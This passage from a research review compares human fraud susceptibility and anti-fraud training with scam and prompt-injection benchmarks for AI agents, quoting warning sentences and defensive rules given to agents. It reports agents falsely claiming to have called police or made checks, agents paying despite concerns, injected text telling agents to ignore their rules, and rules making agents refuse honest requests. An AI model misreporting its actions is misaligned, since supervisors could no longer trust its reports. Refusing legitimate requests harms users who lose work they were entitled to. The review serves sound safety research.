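Injection also reduced the average loss for most models, even where more attacks succeeded. Qwen3-8B lost an average of ¥3,536 per Chinese task without injection and ¥891 with it. According to He and colleagues, the injected text cuts the escalation short because the agent either pays a small sum at once or refuses. Counting only successful attacks would therefore overstate the financial harm from injection.

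### False reports and the missing human baseline

Agents also claimed to have done things they hadn't, such as calling the police. Across the 160 Chinese tasks in SEA, GPT-6 made 54 such claims and Gemini 3.1 made 287. These claims can mislead whoever supervises the agent, because a conversation in which it says it called the police looks safe even if it did nothing. Employees may also report checks they never made, but the research on fraud victims has no measure of this.

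Neither ScamWorld nor SEA tested any people, so we don't know whether an 11% or an 84% deception rate is higher or lower than a person's would be. Roy and colleagues recruited sixteen reviewers, but only to see whether they could tell the invented sites from copies of real phishing pages. The reviewers were right 47.5% of the time, which is evidence that the sites were realistic, but the test didn't measure whether they would have entered a password.

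The rates from phishing experiments and the mock government scam can't serve as a human baseline for agents, because the people in them faced different scams. A fair comparison would give human assistants the same errands, on the same sites and with the same impostor. The assistants would also need to spend an employer's money, since an agent doesn't spend its own and people may be more careful with theirs.

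## Do human risk factors have counterparts in agents?

The most direct way to look for a victim's risk factors in a model is to describe a victim in the prompt and count how many scams the model accepts. Sehwag, Patel and colleagues (2024) did this in *Can LLMs be Scammed?* with three models from 2023, so their results are mainly of historical interest. They wrote 37 short scam scenarios inspired by news stories. Each ended with a question such as "Do you buy the tickets?", which the model had to answer with yes or no and a reason. They then repeated every scenario with a short description of the person receiving the offer. The table shows how often the models answered yes, excluding unusable answers.

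| Description in the prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 9% | 3% |
| An ideal target for this scam | 9% | 19% | 7% |
| Has supportive people to talk to | 7% | 17% | 12% |
| Knows about finance | 6% | 9% | 4% |
| Has recently learned about scams | 3% | 3% | 0% |

Only scam awareness lowered the acceptance rate in all three models. The description of an ideal target doubled GPT-4's rate but cut GPT-3.5's by more than half. Social support, which ought to protect people, had almost the same effect on GPT-4 as the ideal-target description.

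These percentages come from very few answers. GPT-4's increase from 9% to 19% means that it accepted about seven scams instead of three. Even if the description only changed answers from no to yes, four changes in the same direction would happen by chance one time in eight. GPT-3.5's decrease may be a reporting error. It reportedly answered all 37 questions, but three acceptances out of 37 would be 8% and four would be 11%, so 9% is impossible. Llama 2 gave no usable answer to 81% of the scam-aware prompts, so its 0% is based on about seven answers. Unusable answers included repeating the prompt and replying that a language model has no money.

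The study also had no matching set of honest offers, so a scam-aware model may have refused every offer. Some of the scenarios are hard to recognise as scams. In one, a video game on Steam is 75% off, with the expected developer and publisher.

### Giving advice and playing a role

*Fraud-R1* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models, most of them from 2024 or earlier, in two settings. In the assistant setting, the model gave advice about a fraudulent message. In the role-play setting, it took on a role based on the victims in real fraud cases and said what it would do. If the model asked for more information, it received up to three further messages, which added credibility, then urgency, then an emotional appeal. The table shows how often GPT-4o, a 2024 model, identified and rejected the fraud.

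| Type of fraud | As an assistant | In a role |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent services | 98% | 77% |
| Impersonation | 96% | 77% |
| Online relationships | 97% | 72% |
| Phishing | 74% | 57% |
| Fake jobs | 77% | 1% |

All 15 models did worse on all five types of fraud when playing a role, so chance can't explain the difference. When playing a role, 11 rejected fewer than 2% of the fake jobs.

The role-play setting, however, both gives the model a victim's background and requires it to make a decision instead of giving advice. Having to decide could matter on its own, since agents in *ScamWorld* identified far more scams when asked than they avoided while working. The scoring may also explain part of the sharp drop on fake jobs, because a model that kept asking questions for all four rounds counted as deceived. The results can't show which characteristics of a victim make a difference, because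 there was no wary role for comparison.

### Simulated personalities

In *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations*, Kumarage, Johnson and colleagues (2025) varied the personality of a simulated victim. One model posed as a recruiter, a journalist or a funding agency and tried to get personal data, financial details or intellectual property. Another played a victim with a high or low level of one of the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. According to *Can We End the Cat-and-Mouse Game?* (2025), Asfour and colleagues had earlier put the same traits into GPT-4 prompts to simulate reactions to phishing emails.

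In 900 malicious conversations, the attacker had the most complete success against agreeable and conscientious victims. Kumarage and colleagues argue that this matches research on people. But some of the studies they cite link low conscientiousness to careless behaviour online, while others link high conscientiousness to obeying requests that look official, so a result in either direction would have matched some of them. In the Ontario survey of older adults, fraud victims were less conscientious than other people and no more agreeable.

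Newer models can closely follow the victim profile they are given. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) had ten current models play both sides of a scam in which a seller offers free furniture and keeps the delivery fee. The study mainly tested whether models would run the scam, but it also gave the buyers four different personas. When the seller went along with the scam, the three more trusting buyers paid in 87–92% of conversations, compared with 21% for the guarded buyer.

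Each buyer's prompt specified what it needed before it would pay. A cautious buyer could accept paying half in advance, while a guarded one needed evidence of an identifiable person, such as a phone number. When Kimi K3 played both sides, the seller made up a phone number for the guarded buyer 16 times, and the buyer paid every time. This is good evidence that models can stick to a role, but much weaker evidence that caution protects an agent, because the buyers were following instructions about when to pay.

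### Imitating a victim or working for one

Whether a persona makes a model imitate a human victim realistically is a separate question from whether it changes how a deployed agent responds to fraud. Most persona studies address only the first.

Some uses of simulated victims mainly require convincing messages, so a simulation can be useful even if its chance of being deceived doesn't match a real person's. The system in *Victim as a Service* (2025) uses models to play victims, which keeps real scammers talking and helps researchers learn about their methods. *A Synthetic Conversational Smishing Dataset for Social Engineering Detection* (2026) describes 3,201 invented conversations covering eight types of scam that often target older people.

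To measure susceptibility with simulated victims, researchers would first have to show that a model with a given profile falls for the same scams as people with that profile, and about as often. None of the persona studies above made this comparison. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) uses a suitable method in research on website design, comparing the first clicks of simulated users with those of real ones.

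Without such a check, personas are likely to exaggerate the effect of personality. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) used Big Five statements to vary agents' willingness to take risks. The intended level correlated at 0.88 with the agents' actual risk-taking. In people, a personality trait rarely correlates above 0.20 with a specific behaviour. The statements also unintentionally changed how the agents learned. A study that used such personas to find risk factors could therefore find strong effects that barely exist in people.

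A deployed agent that pays bills for a lonely 80-year-old may also learn about its user's life from emails and calendars, but nobody tells it to behave like that user. To test whether the user's characteristics matter, researchers could give an agent the same payment tools and the same scam in every trial, and change only what it knows about its user. No study of fraud appears to have done this. ScamWorld gave all its agents the same short, neutral instructions.

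### Possible counterparts

Leaving personas aside, some human risk factors may have counterparts in how developers build an agent and how its owner uses it.

| Human risk factor | Nearest counterpart in an agent | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker cognition | A less capable model | Tested, with mixed results |
| Low scam awareness | No warning in the instructions | Tested |
| Earlier victimisation | The same model failing repeatedly, in every copy | Partly tested |
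| Isolation | No independent way to check a request | Tested only together with other changes |
| Answering unknown callers | Reading channels that strangers can write to | Plausible but untested |
| Habitual obedience | Training to finish tasks | Plausible but untested |
| Money worries | A user's request for the cheapest option | Plausible but untested |
| Loneliness, shame and greed | None | No clear meaning |
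| Age | None, although an older model may know fewer recent scams | No clear meaning |

**Cognition.** Less capable models often seem easier to deceive. In the tests by He and colleagues, the small Qwen3-8B fell for about five times as many Chinese scams as GPT-6. But these models also differ in how their developers trained them. Comparing sizes within one family is fairer, and there larger models are not reliably harder to deceive. In Fraud-R1, the 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 (2024) had overall defence rates of 58%, 58% and 64%. In the dark-pattern experiments by Cuvin and colleagues, the largest Qwen2.5-VL model fell for more patterns than the smallest.

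**Exposure.** An agent's owner largely decides how many fraud attempts it encounters. An agent that reads a public inbox will receive more of them than one that reads messages only from approved suppliers. Agents can also come across scams on their own. ScamWorld documents a fake ALDI supermarket site that appeared in Google's sponsored search results in 2026. But its tests start with the agent already on the scam site, so they don't measure how often an agent would reach one. Researchers could measure this by giving agents ordinary shopping tasks on the open web, with payments disabled, and counting the scam sites they visit.

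**Isolation.** A person with nobody to ask resembles an agent with no independent way to verify a request. The scams in which He et al. blocked the agent's ways of checking also differed from the other scams in other respects, so their results can't show the effect of isolation alone.

Being able to check a claim is also different from being willing to check it. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) separates the two in a customer service simulation. The customer agents have three levels of trust, which affect how readily they check a claim, but they all have the same tools for looking up facts. A fraud experiment could instead keep the instructions the same and remove the tools.

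**Obedience.** An employee who obeys the boss without question resembles an agent that puts finishing the task first. Agents in ScamWorld that paid despite a concern usually cited the user's request. After the main warning sign appeared, deceived agents took a median of only two actions before the final step, and they opened an "About", terms, reviews or contact page in only 13 of 492 episodes.

This behaviour fits the idea that training to complete tasks makes agents careless, but doesn't prove it. Some agents treated a spending limit as permission to pay unexpected fees, yet ScamWorld found no clear link between having an explicit budget and going ahead despite a concern. A better test would compare the same model before and after the stage of training that rewards it for completing tasks.

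**Earlier victimisation.** People who have lost money to fraud often lose money again. The closest equivalent for agents is that a scam which works once will probably work again on the same agent and on every copy of it.

ScamWorld's data suggest that whether an agent is deceived depends partly on the site. Three models attempted each task twice, once with an added statement that payments were real. The two attempts differed in whether the scam succeeded in 138 of 1,131 pairs (12%). If success had depended only on each model's average deception rate and not on the site, about 37% of pairs would have differed. Different models also tend to fail on the same sites. Thirteen sites fooled all six models, whereas we would expect fewer than one if the models' failures were independent.

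Squire's conversations were similarly repetitive, even though the settings allowed the models' answers to vary. When GPT-6.1 Sol Pro played both sides, the buyer paid in all 90 conversations with the three more trusting personas and in none of the 30 with the guarded one.

When agents all fail on the same scams, the risk changes even if the average failure rate stays the same. Suppose a typical scam email fools 1% of clerks. If a fraudster sends it to 1,000 clerks who decide independently, about ten will pay. But if 1,000 firms use identical agents that always respond alike, and 1% of scams fool those agents, then 99 scams out of 100 will earn nothing and one will fool every firm. A fraudster with access to the same agent could test scams on it privately and send only one that works. Fraudsters who target people can reuse a list of past victims, but with identical agents it would be more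 useful to reuse the message.

A user's money worries might affect an agent indirectly. Someone who can't afford a normal deposit may ask for the cheapest flat available, which could lead the agent to fraudulent listings. A counterpart to greed is harder to find. Agents often paid into fraudulent investments in ScamWorld, but the user had asked them to invest. In some scenarios by He and colleagues, the agent had its own daily allowance of $100,000, which accounted for 69% of the losses in those scenarios. These scenarios don't test greed either, because the agent had nothing to gain personally from keeping or increasing the money.

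Loneliness makes a person value a scammer's company, but there is no obvious reason why an agent that pays invoices would value it. Shame mainly affects whether victims report a fraud. An agent's false claim that it has called the police can also hide a failure, but researchers can check the claim against a log of the agent's actions, a record they don't have for most human victims.

### Testing a risk factor and a tactic together

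Even if isolation or obedience has a good counterpart in agents, that doesn't tell us which tactic will deceive them. For that, researchers need to test for an interaction by varying the risk factor and the tactic independently. For example, they could send agents the same false invoice, with or without a claim of authority, and let only half of the agents phone the supplier. The results might look like this invented example:

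| | Plain message | Message with claimed authority |
|---|---|---|
| Agent can phone the supplier | 20% pay | 30% pay |
| Agent can't phone the supplier | 30% pay | 60% pay |

Authority multiplies the rate by 1.5 in the top row and by 2 in the bottom row, so it works better on isolated agents.

Researchers would need about 900 independent runs for each of the four combinations, or roughly 3,500 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in this example. That is feasible with agents, but the runs should cover many scams because repeated runs of one scam tend to end the same way. The experiment would also need genuine invoices to check that the agents weren't just refusing to pay every invoice.

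No study appears to have run this kind of test on agents with tools, but several have done parts of it:

- Sehwag and colleagues tested 148 scenarios with personas and 222 with persuasion principles, but never combined a persona with a principle.
- Yuan and colleagues used the same generic, ordinary victim in all their simulated conversations.
- Kumarage and colleagues combined personality traits with different attacker roles, and found that highly conscientious victims were especially vulnerable to a supposed funding agency. But they had only about 30 malicious conversations for each combination of trait level and role, and a role may involve several tactics.
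- In Squire's study, an offer to split the payment worked on cautious buyers but not on guarded ones. This is an interaction, but the prompts had specified it in advance.
- *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025) combined seller and buyer personas in a negotiation game outside fraud. Competitive or cunning sellers did best against altruistic or cooperative buyers. That doesn't require an interaction, since a tough seller and a soft buyer could each raise the price separately.

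There is some evidence that the best tactic depends on the agent. The effect of urgency varied widely between the browser frameworks that Wu and colleagues tested, but that difference is unrelated to any human risk factor.

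## Does anti-fraud training work on people?

Two studies link knowledge of fraud to resisting it, which suggests that teaching people about scams could help. In the mock government scam, the people who went along knew less about scams than the sceptics did. *In their own words* surveyed people who had encountered real fraud attempts, and found that 15.3% of those who drew on their knowledge of fraud became victims, compared with 35.6% of those who didn't. But anyone who sees through a scam is likely to say afterwards that knowledge helped. To find out whether teaching protects people, researchers have to teach some people and not others, and then try to deceive both groups.

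The answer also depends on what researchers measure. A 2024 Leiden University meta-analysis of 69 studies, quoted by the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive, found that training improved knowledge and attitudes but barely changed behaviour. *Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies* (2021) found that 45 of 82 older studies reported too little data to calculate an effect size.

### Better judgement or more suspicion

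People who fall for fewer frauds after training may have become better at telling frauds from genuine messages, or they may just be refusing more of everything. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates these changes. It uses H, the share of frauds a person rejects, and F, the share of genuine messages the same person rejects:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means a greater readiness to say no. In this invented example, two kinds of training raise the share of rejected frauds by the same amount:

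| | Frauds rejected | Genuine messages rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| After training that improves discrimination | 85% | 3.6% | 2.83 | 0.38 |
| After training that only raises suspicion | 85% | 22% | 1.81 | −0.13 |

If a clerk receives ten frauds and 1,000 genuine requests, the extra suspicion stops one or two more frauds but blocks another 120 genuine requests. Most workplace trials contain only frauds, so their results can't show whether training improved people's judgement or just made them more suspicious.

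### Yearly courses and lessons after a click

Many employers give staff a yearly security course and also send them fake phishing emails. An employee who clicks a link in one of the emails sees a short lesson. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) studied both methods among 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system. Staff received one fake email a month for eight months of 2023. The hospital randomly assigned them to one of four kinds of lesson or to a control group that saw only an error page.

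Trained employees clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, whose average click rate across the ten emails was about 14%. The choice of email mattered far more, with 1.8% clicking on a message about their Outlook password and 30.8% on one about vacation policy. By the end, 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

How recently employees had taken the yearly course made no significant difference to how often they clicked. The comparison wasn't randomised, and nearly everyone had taken the course at some point, so it could have missed a small, lasting benefit. But if the course gave protection that wore off over the year, recently trained staff should have clicked less.

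*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) found that employees assigned to training fell for fake emails more often than those who weren't. Over 15 months, 14,773 employees of a large company each received eight fake emails, and half of them saw a lesson page if they fell for one. That half clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 for the other half, and took dangerous actions, such as entering a password, more often (2,730 times against 2,155).

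Lain and colleagues suggest that the lesson gave people a false sense of security. Of those who remembered the page, 43% said it had made them feel safe, and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. Their guess is reasonable, but we can't tell from the questionnaire whether these were the people who clicked again.

A third large evaluation, *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025), found that training at a financial technology firm had no significant effect on clicks (p = 0.45) or reporting (p = 0.42). The click rate rose from 7% for the fake emails that were easiest to spot to 15% for the hardest.

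More favourable results often come from comparing a workforce with itself over time. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), a study of more than 1,300 employees, found that the share who fell for fake emails dropped from 8.5% in January to about 4.2% in the last quarter. The study had no untrained group, so it is hard to say how much of the drop was due to learning. At the hospital, changing the email alone could move the click rate by almost 30 percentage points.

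### Why the lesson pages do so little

Lesson pages reach only people who click, a median of 10% of hospital staff for each email. Depending on the type of lesson, 37% to 51% of visits lasted zero seconds, and employees completed only 24% of the lessons.

People who completed an interactive lesson with questions to answer later had 19% lower odds of clicking than those who left theirs unfinished. Completing a static page made no significant difference, and each additional static page was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking. Ho and colleagues argue that the interactive lessons probably taught something, because if the difference arose only because careful people finish their training, those who finished static pages should have done better too. However, employees completed fewer interactive lessons than static pages, so the people who finished the interactive ones may have been unusually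 motivated.

People who click on a fake phishing email and then see a lesson may become more likely to click on the next one. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed records from 17 fake phishing campaigns sent to 19,341 university staff between 2016 and 2020. Staff who clicked on one fake email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who hadn't clicked. Most of this gap arose because some people click more than others. After adjusting for that, the researchers estimated that a click and its lesson raised the chance of clicking on the next email by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

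Everyone who clicked saw a lesson, so this result could be due to the lesson, the click or both. People may have learned that clicking had no bad consequences. The increase was larger when the next email used similar persuasion cues, but it should have been smaller if people learn to recognise a tactic after falling for it.

The increase almost disappeared with pages that explained how phishing exploits emotions and mental shortcuts, or that urged people to report suspicious emails. It was slightly larger with pages that marked the warning signs in the email. But each of the 17 campaigns had its own email and page, so they are weak evidence about which page design is best.

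Simple reminders may provide most of whatever benefit there is. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a later study by Lain's team, delayed lessons worked as well as immediate ones, and rewards added nothing. Ho and colleagues report that employees who received only emails warning of consequences for future failures did as well as those who received training. In *Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention*, a health care trial, 44% of those who received a shorter prompt clicked on a fake phishing email, compared with 65% of the control group, but the groups were too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

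Practising on realistic messages may be better than learning general rules. In *Employee risk recognition and reporting of malicious elicitations*, people who had trained to recognise risky requests had 2.58 times the odds of reporting malicious test messages, compared with people who had taken awareness training. This is promising, but reports of malicious messages alone don't show that people got better at telling them apart from legitimate ones.

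Staff also report many harmless messages. In the trial by Lain and colleagues, employees reported 7,191 emails that weren't part of the exercise, and 3,531 of them were benign. Reporting a harmless email has little consequence for an employee, but refusing to pay a genuine supplier can cause real trouble.

### Warning people by telephone

In an experiment by Scheibe and colleagues (2014), volunteers from an AARP call centre telephoned people who had already lost money to fraud. They warned some about one scam and others about a different one, and asked a control group about television. Two or four weeks later, a caller told participants they qualified for a federal grant and asked them to accept a package containing an invoice for a $279 fee. *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* (Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda, 2024) gives the sample as 895 people.

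Stanford Center on Longevity's *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers* found that warning people about either the same scam or a different one reduced the number who accepted without hesitation. The warning about the same scam produced more flat refusals, but it worked only at two weeks. The warning about a different scam still had an effect at four weeks, although it mainly led people to accept the package sceptically rather than confidently, and they may still pay the fee.

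One effect may have lasted longer than the other because people forget the details of a scam sooner than the general idea that callers may be dishonest. If so, the longer-lasting effect was closer to general suspicion. The experiment included no honest offer, so it can't show whether this is true.

An earlier AARP trial, from 2003, had a similar design. Volunteers reached 119 people on call lists that the FBI had seized from fraudsters. A warning made them significantly less likely to go along with a fraudulent pitch within the next five days. People who had made their own plan for ending a sales call responded less to the later pitch, according to the FTC's *A Review of Scam Prevention Messaging Research* (2024). Telling people to imagine a robber in a ski mask at the door did not help.

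Even people who remember a warning well may be deceived if they have no chance to think. Daiku, Kugihara and colleagues argue in *Effective forewarning requires central route processing* (2020) that forewarning works only when people think carefully about the message that follows. Fraudsters often use fear and urgency to prevent such careful thought.

### A three-minute lesson with a fair test

*Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?* (Burke, Kieffer and colleagues, 2021) provides the clearest evidence that training helps people tell fraudulent offers from genuine ones. The study randomly assigned 1,976 American adults to a three-minute video about investment fraud, the same lesson as text, or no lesson. Participants then rated from 1 to 10 how likely they would be to invest in two fraudulent offers and one genuine one. Three months later, half of those who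 had received a lesson got the other version as a reminder, and everyone was due to be tested again at six months.

| | Fraudulent offers | Genuine offers |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately, no lesson | 5.41 | 5.14 |
| Immediately, after text | 3.03 | 4.51 |
| Immediately, after video | 3.21 | 4.80 |
| Six months, no lesson | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Six months, one lesson | 5.6–5.7 | 4.5–4.8 |
| Six months, lesson and reminder | 5.2 | 4.6 |

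Immediately after the text lesson, interest in the fraudulent offers fell by 2.4 points and interest in the genuine offer by 0.6. So people became a little more suspicious in general, but most of the change came from getting better at telling fraudulent offers from genuine ones. By six months, a single lesson had no detectable effect. A lesson with a reminder still reduced interest in the fraudulent offers by about half a point and had no significant effect on interest in the genuine ones, but even this group preferred the fraudulent offers.

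The lesson covered five techniques, including claimed expertise, social proof, scarcity and reciprocity. The fraudulent offers used several of them, so people could do well by rejecting any offer that did. That wouldn't help a clerk with a false invoice that uses none of them, and it could lead someone to reject a genuine offer with a real deadline. The ratings also measure what people said they would do with imaginary money.

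At six months, almost all the benefit of the reminder went to people in the top two-thirds for cognitive ability, and the pattern was similar for financial literacy. Among the lowest third for cognitive ability, people who had received only the text rated the chance of a loss on the fraudulent offers 5.9 percentage points lower than untrained people did. People who went along with the mock government scam had scored lower on financial literacy, so a written lesson may fail to help many of the people at greatest risk.

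Education can also increase people's trust in genuine services. *Navigating the Rise in Non-Institutional Digital Fraud* (Byrne, Putman and colleagues, 2024) reports a laboratory experiment with very small businesses in Nigeria, in which lessons improved knowledge and increased trust in digital financial services. However, greater trust may not lead to better decisions about particular messages.

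Other lessons have faded faster than this one. The FTC's review describes a security course whose benefits disappeared within a month. In another study, a leaflet about technical support scams gave no protection against a staged scam two weeks later.

### Warnings from banks and at the moment of payment

Jensen and colleagues studied real fraud cases instead of test messages. In September 2020, the Danish bank Spar Nord sent clients over 40 an online message warning about callers who pose as banks, police or tax officials. The researchers compared how fraud changed among older and younger clients, and also compared clients on either side of the age limit. They found no significant effect. With only 247 fraud victims, they could have missed a modest benefit, and many clients may never have read the message.

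People don't have to remember a warning that appears when they pay, but they can still ignore it or explain it away. *Mental States* describes interviews with 17 fraud victims, nine of whom had seen a warning from the payment platform. Some took it for a general notice or a software fault, and two asked the scammer about it. Because all 17 were victims, we can't tell from the interviews how many other people the warnings protected.

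The FTC's review concludes that fraud warnings often fail, partly because people get used to them. Fraudsters also coach victims to ignore them, as some have done with people buying gift cards in shops. Warnings work better when they interrupt the task and require a decision, or when they seem to be about the specific transaction.

The evidence is stronger for warnings on suspicious emails. In the trial by Lain and colleagues, employees clicked 3,964 times without a warning, 1,427 times with a short one and 1,289 times with a detailed one. If the groups were about the same size, either warning cut clicks by roughly two-thirds. But the company added warnings only to its fake phishing emails. In normal use, some warnings would appear on genuine emails, and people might start to ignore the warnings or reject genuine messages.

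A payment delay could give victims time to calm down or ask someone for advice. The FTC's review describes a field test in which people learned about scammers' tactics and the value of waiting to decide until they had checked an offer. They were much less likely to engage with a later fraudulent offer, but the test couldn't show whether the advice to wait was the reason. A bank-imposed delay might work differently, since the victim doesn't have to remember to wait.

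### Which kinds of training have support

The evidence is strongest for personal warnings and for short lessons with reminders, though it supports their effects only for limited periods. There is little evidence that yearly courses or mass messages change behaviour.

| Method | Outcome measured | How long any effect lasted | Effect on genuine messages | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly course | Clicks on fake emails | No link with time since the course | Not measured | None for behaviour |
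| Lesson after a click | Clicks on fake emails | Small benefit over eight months in one trial, none or harm in others | Not measured | Weak |
| Practice with risky requests | Reports of malicious messages | Throughout the test period | Unclear | Promising |
| Telephone warning | Acceptance of a mock scam | Two to four weeks | Not measured | Good for earlier victims |
| One short investment lesson | Stated willingness to invest | Gone by six months | Slightly less interest at first | Good in the short term |
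| The same lesson with a reminder | Stated willingness to invest | At least three months after the reminder | No significant effect | Good, but not for people with lower cognitive ability |
| Mass message from a bank | Real fraud cases | No effect found | Not measured | None |
| Warning on an email | Clicks on fake emails | Over a 15-month trial | Not measured | Good |
| Warning at payment | Responses to warnings, victims' accounts | Unclear | Unclear | Mixed, depending on design |

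## Do the same lessons protect agents?

The main remedies for people each have a rough equivalent that researchers have tried on agents:

| Remedy for people | Nearest version for an agent |
|---|---|
| Warning shortly before a scam | A sentence added to the user's request |
| Security course | Written rules in the agent's standing instructions |
| Practice with fake attacks | Training on simulated scams, with rewards for good responses |
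| Call-backs, second approvals and spending limits | Checks by separate software before the agent acts |

As with people, a fair test also has to count how many honest requests each remedy makes the agent turn down.

### A one-sentence warning

*ScamWorld* added one sentence to the user's request: "some websites may be scams; check before you pay or share details." It tested this warning on Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash.

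| | No warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Deceived, all scams | 25% | About 1% |
| Deceived, scams involving a payment | 34% | 2% |
| Tasks completed on honest sites | 159 of 159 | 154 of 159 |

The warning helped both agents that had noticed a problem and agents that hadn't. It prevented 130 of the 132 failures in which the agent had named a specific risk before paying, and 146 of the 155 in which it had named none. One agent had put $200 into the plan that promised an 8,000% return. With the warning, the same model stopped at its first step and pointed out that the return was impossible.

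By contrast, telling the agents that their payments were real lowered deception by only one point. The agents could identify almost all of these sites as scams when asked, so the warning probably worked by making them consider whether a site was a scam during the task.

Even five lost tasks on honest sites matter, because honest sites are much more common than scams. If one site in 1,000 is a scam, then in 100,000 tasks the warning would stop 24 scams but also about 3,100 honest purchases and bookings. That could still be worthwhile if the agent only stops to ask the user a question. The estimate comes from 159 attempts, so the true loss rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 7%. It may be higher on the open web, because some of the fake trust signals in *ScamWorld* appear only on its scam sites.

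The most comparable study in humans is Lain and colleagues' trial of email warnings, but those warnings appeared only on simulated phishing emails. The agents received a warning with every request, honest or not, which is a fairer test.

### Written rules

1Password repeated its workplace test after giving the eight models about 1,200 words of security guidance. Meller reports that critical failures across three runs fell from 287 to 10. The weakest models gained most. Gemini 2.5 Flash's safety score rose from 35% to 95%, while Claude Opus 4.6's rose from 92% to 98%.

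One rule was to read a web address from its right-hand end, where the real owner's domain appears, before opening the link. With the guidance, Opus flagged the link while summarising the inbox and no longer entered the user's password on the imitation site. The guidance worked less consistently on meeting notes that contained passwords. Help Net Security reports that six of the eight models now reliably refused to forward the notes, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still forwarded them every time.

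Meller compares the guidance to staff training that teaches people how to recognise trouble and allows them to question a request from the boss. The result is much better than anything yearly security courses have achieved with people. But 1Password wrote both the guidance and the test. The guidance mentions none of the test's scenarios, but it covers the same kinds of trap. 1Password also reports no results for honest requests, so we don't know how much useful work the models refused.

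He and colleagues did test honest requests. Their standard instructions already told agents to check suspicious requests independently. The researchers added five rules, including to verify the requester before any transfer, never to enter a password on an outside page, and not to let urgency override a check. The table shows how often attacks succeeded.

| | Chinese | English | Chinese with injection | English with injection |
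|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 43.1% | 68.8% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.4 with the rules | 0.6% | 16.3% | 45.0% | 70.6% |
| GLM-5 | 61.8% | 53.7% | 56.2% | 23.8% |
| GLM-5 with the rules | 36.9% | 35.0% | 50.0% | 21.3% |

The 0.6%, one success in 160 attempts, is the best of the four results for GPT-5.4. In English, one scam in six still worked, and with prompt injection the rules made almost no difference. Awareness of fraud may not help much against such attacks, because the injected text includes an instruction to ignore the agent's rules.

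The rules also affected honest requests, of which there were 40 in each language:

| | Completed, Chinese | Completed, English | Refused, Chinese | Refused, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 47.5% | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| GPT-5.4 with the rules | 27.5% | 35.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5 with the rules | 90.0% | 85.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

In Chinese, GPT-5.4 refused four more honest requests but completed as many as before. Far fewer scams succeeded, so it must have become better at telling scams from honest requests, although an assistant that completes barely a quarter of honest requests isn't much use. In English, it fell for fewer scams but also completed fewer honest requests, so some of the improvement may just be greater suspicion of all requests.

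GLM-5's results are more encouraging. With the rules, it checked first and then completed 82.5% of the honest Chinese requests, up from 10% without them.

### When cautions do little

Other written cautions have achieved much less. Three of the browser frameworks that Wu and colleagues tested had cautions built in. LiteWebAgent's instructions confined the agent to the current task, Agent-E's included a warning about login requests, and SeeAct's required the agent to stop when an action was harmful. Attacks on these frameworks succeeded 72%, 71% and 66% of the time, respectively, compared with 67% and 63% for the two frameworks for which Wu and colleagues mention no such cautions. The frameworks differ in other ways too, so this comparison can't show that the cautions had no effect. But when Wu and colleagues added safety rules to the agents' instructions, this was the weakest of the five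 defences they tried.

The age of the models may partly explain why one sentence worked so well in *ScamWorld* when whole sets of rules did so little here. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. A reminder can only help a model that can recognise the scam, as the models in *ScamWorld* could. The content of the caution may also matter. "Stop if an action is harmful" leaves the agent to work out what is harmful, whereas the *ScamWorld* sentence specifies scams and when to look for them. Testing both cautions on both sets of pages with the same model would help separate these explanations.

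A small model may also be unable to make much use of advice. In a study by He and colleagues, another model wrote and selected safety instructions for Qwen3-8B, and the best version reduced the success rate of Chinese scams only from 84.3% to 73.8%. Similarly, the investment lesson that Burke and colleagues tested had lasting benefits mainly for people with higher cognitive ability. In 1Password's results, by contrast, the weakest models gained the most, but even those were commercial models and probably much more capable than Qwen3-8B.

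### Claims of checks that never happened

Rules about checking can also lead an agent to make more false claims about what it has done. Across the 160 Chinese scams, GLM-5 made 187 such claims without the five rules and 221 with them. The automatically written instructions raised Qwen3-8B's count from 120 to 238.

GLM-5's real checks increased from 15% to 32% of those it could have made, even though He et al. argue that it replaced real checks with invented ones. A simpler explanation is that the rules made checking a more common topic, so the agent both checked and claimed to have checked more often. Some of the increase in claims may not be real, because the model that counted them sometimes included conditional statements.

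The effect was not general. GLM-5's count hardly changed in English (130 without the rules, 131 with them), and GPT-5.4's fell in both languages.

### Practice against simulated scams

Practice with fake phishing emails has done little to protect employees. The equivalent for a model is reinforcement learning, in which software scores the model's behaviour and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

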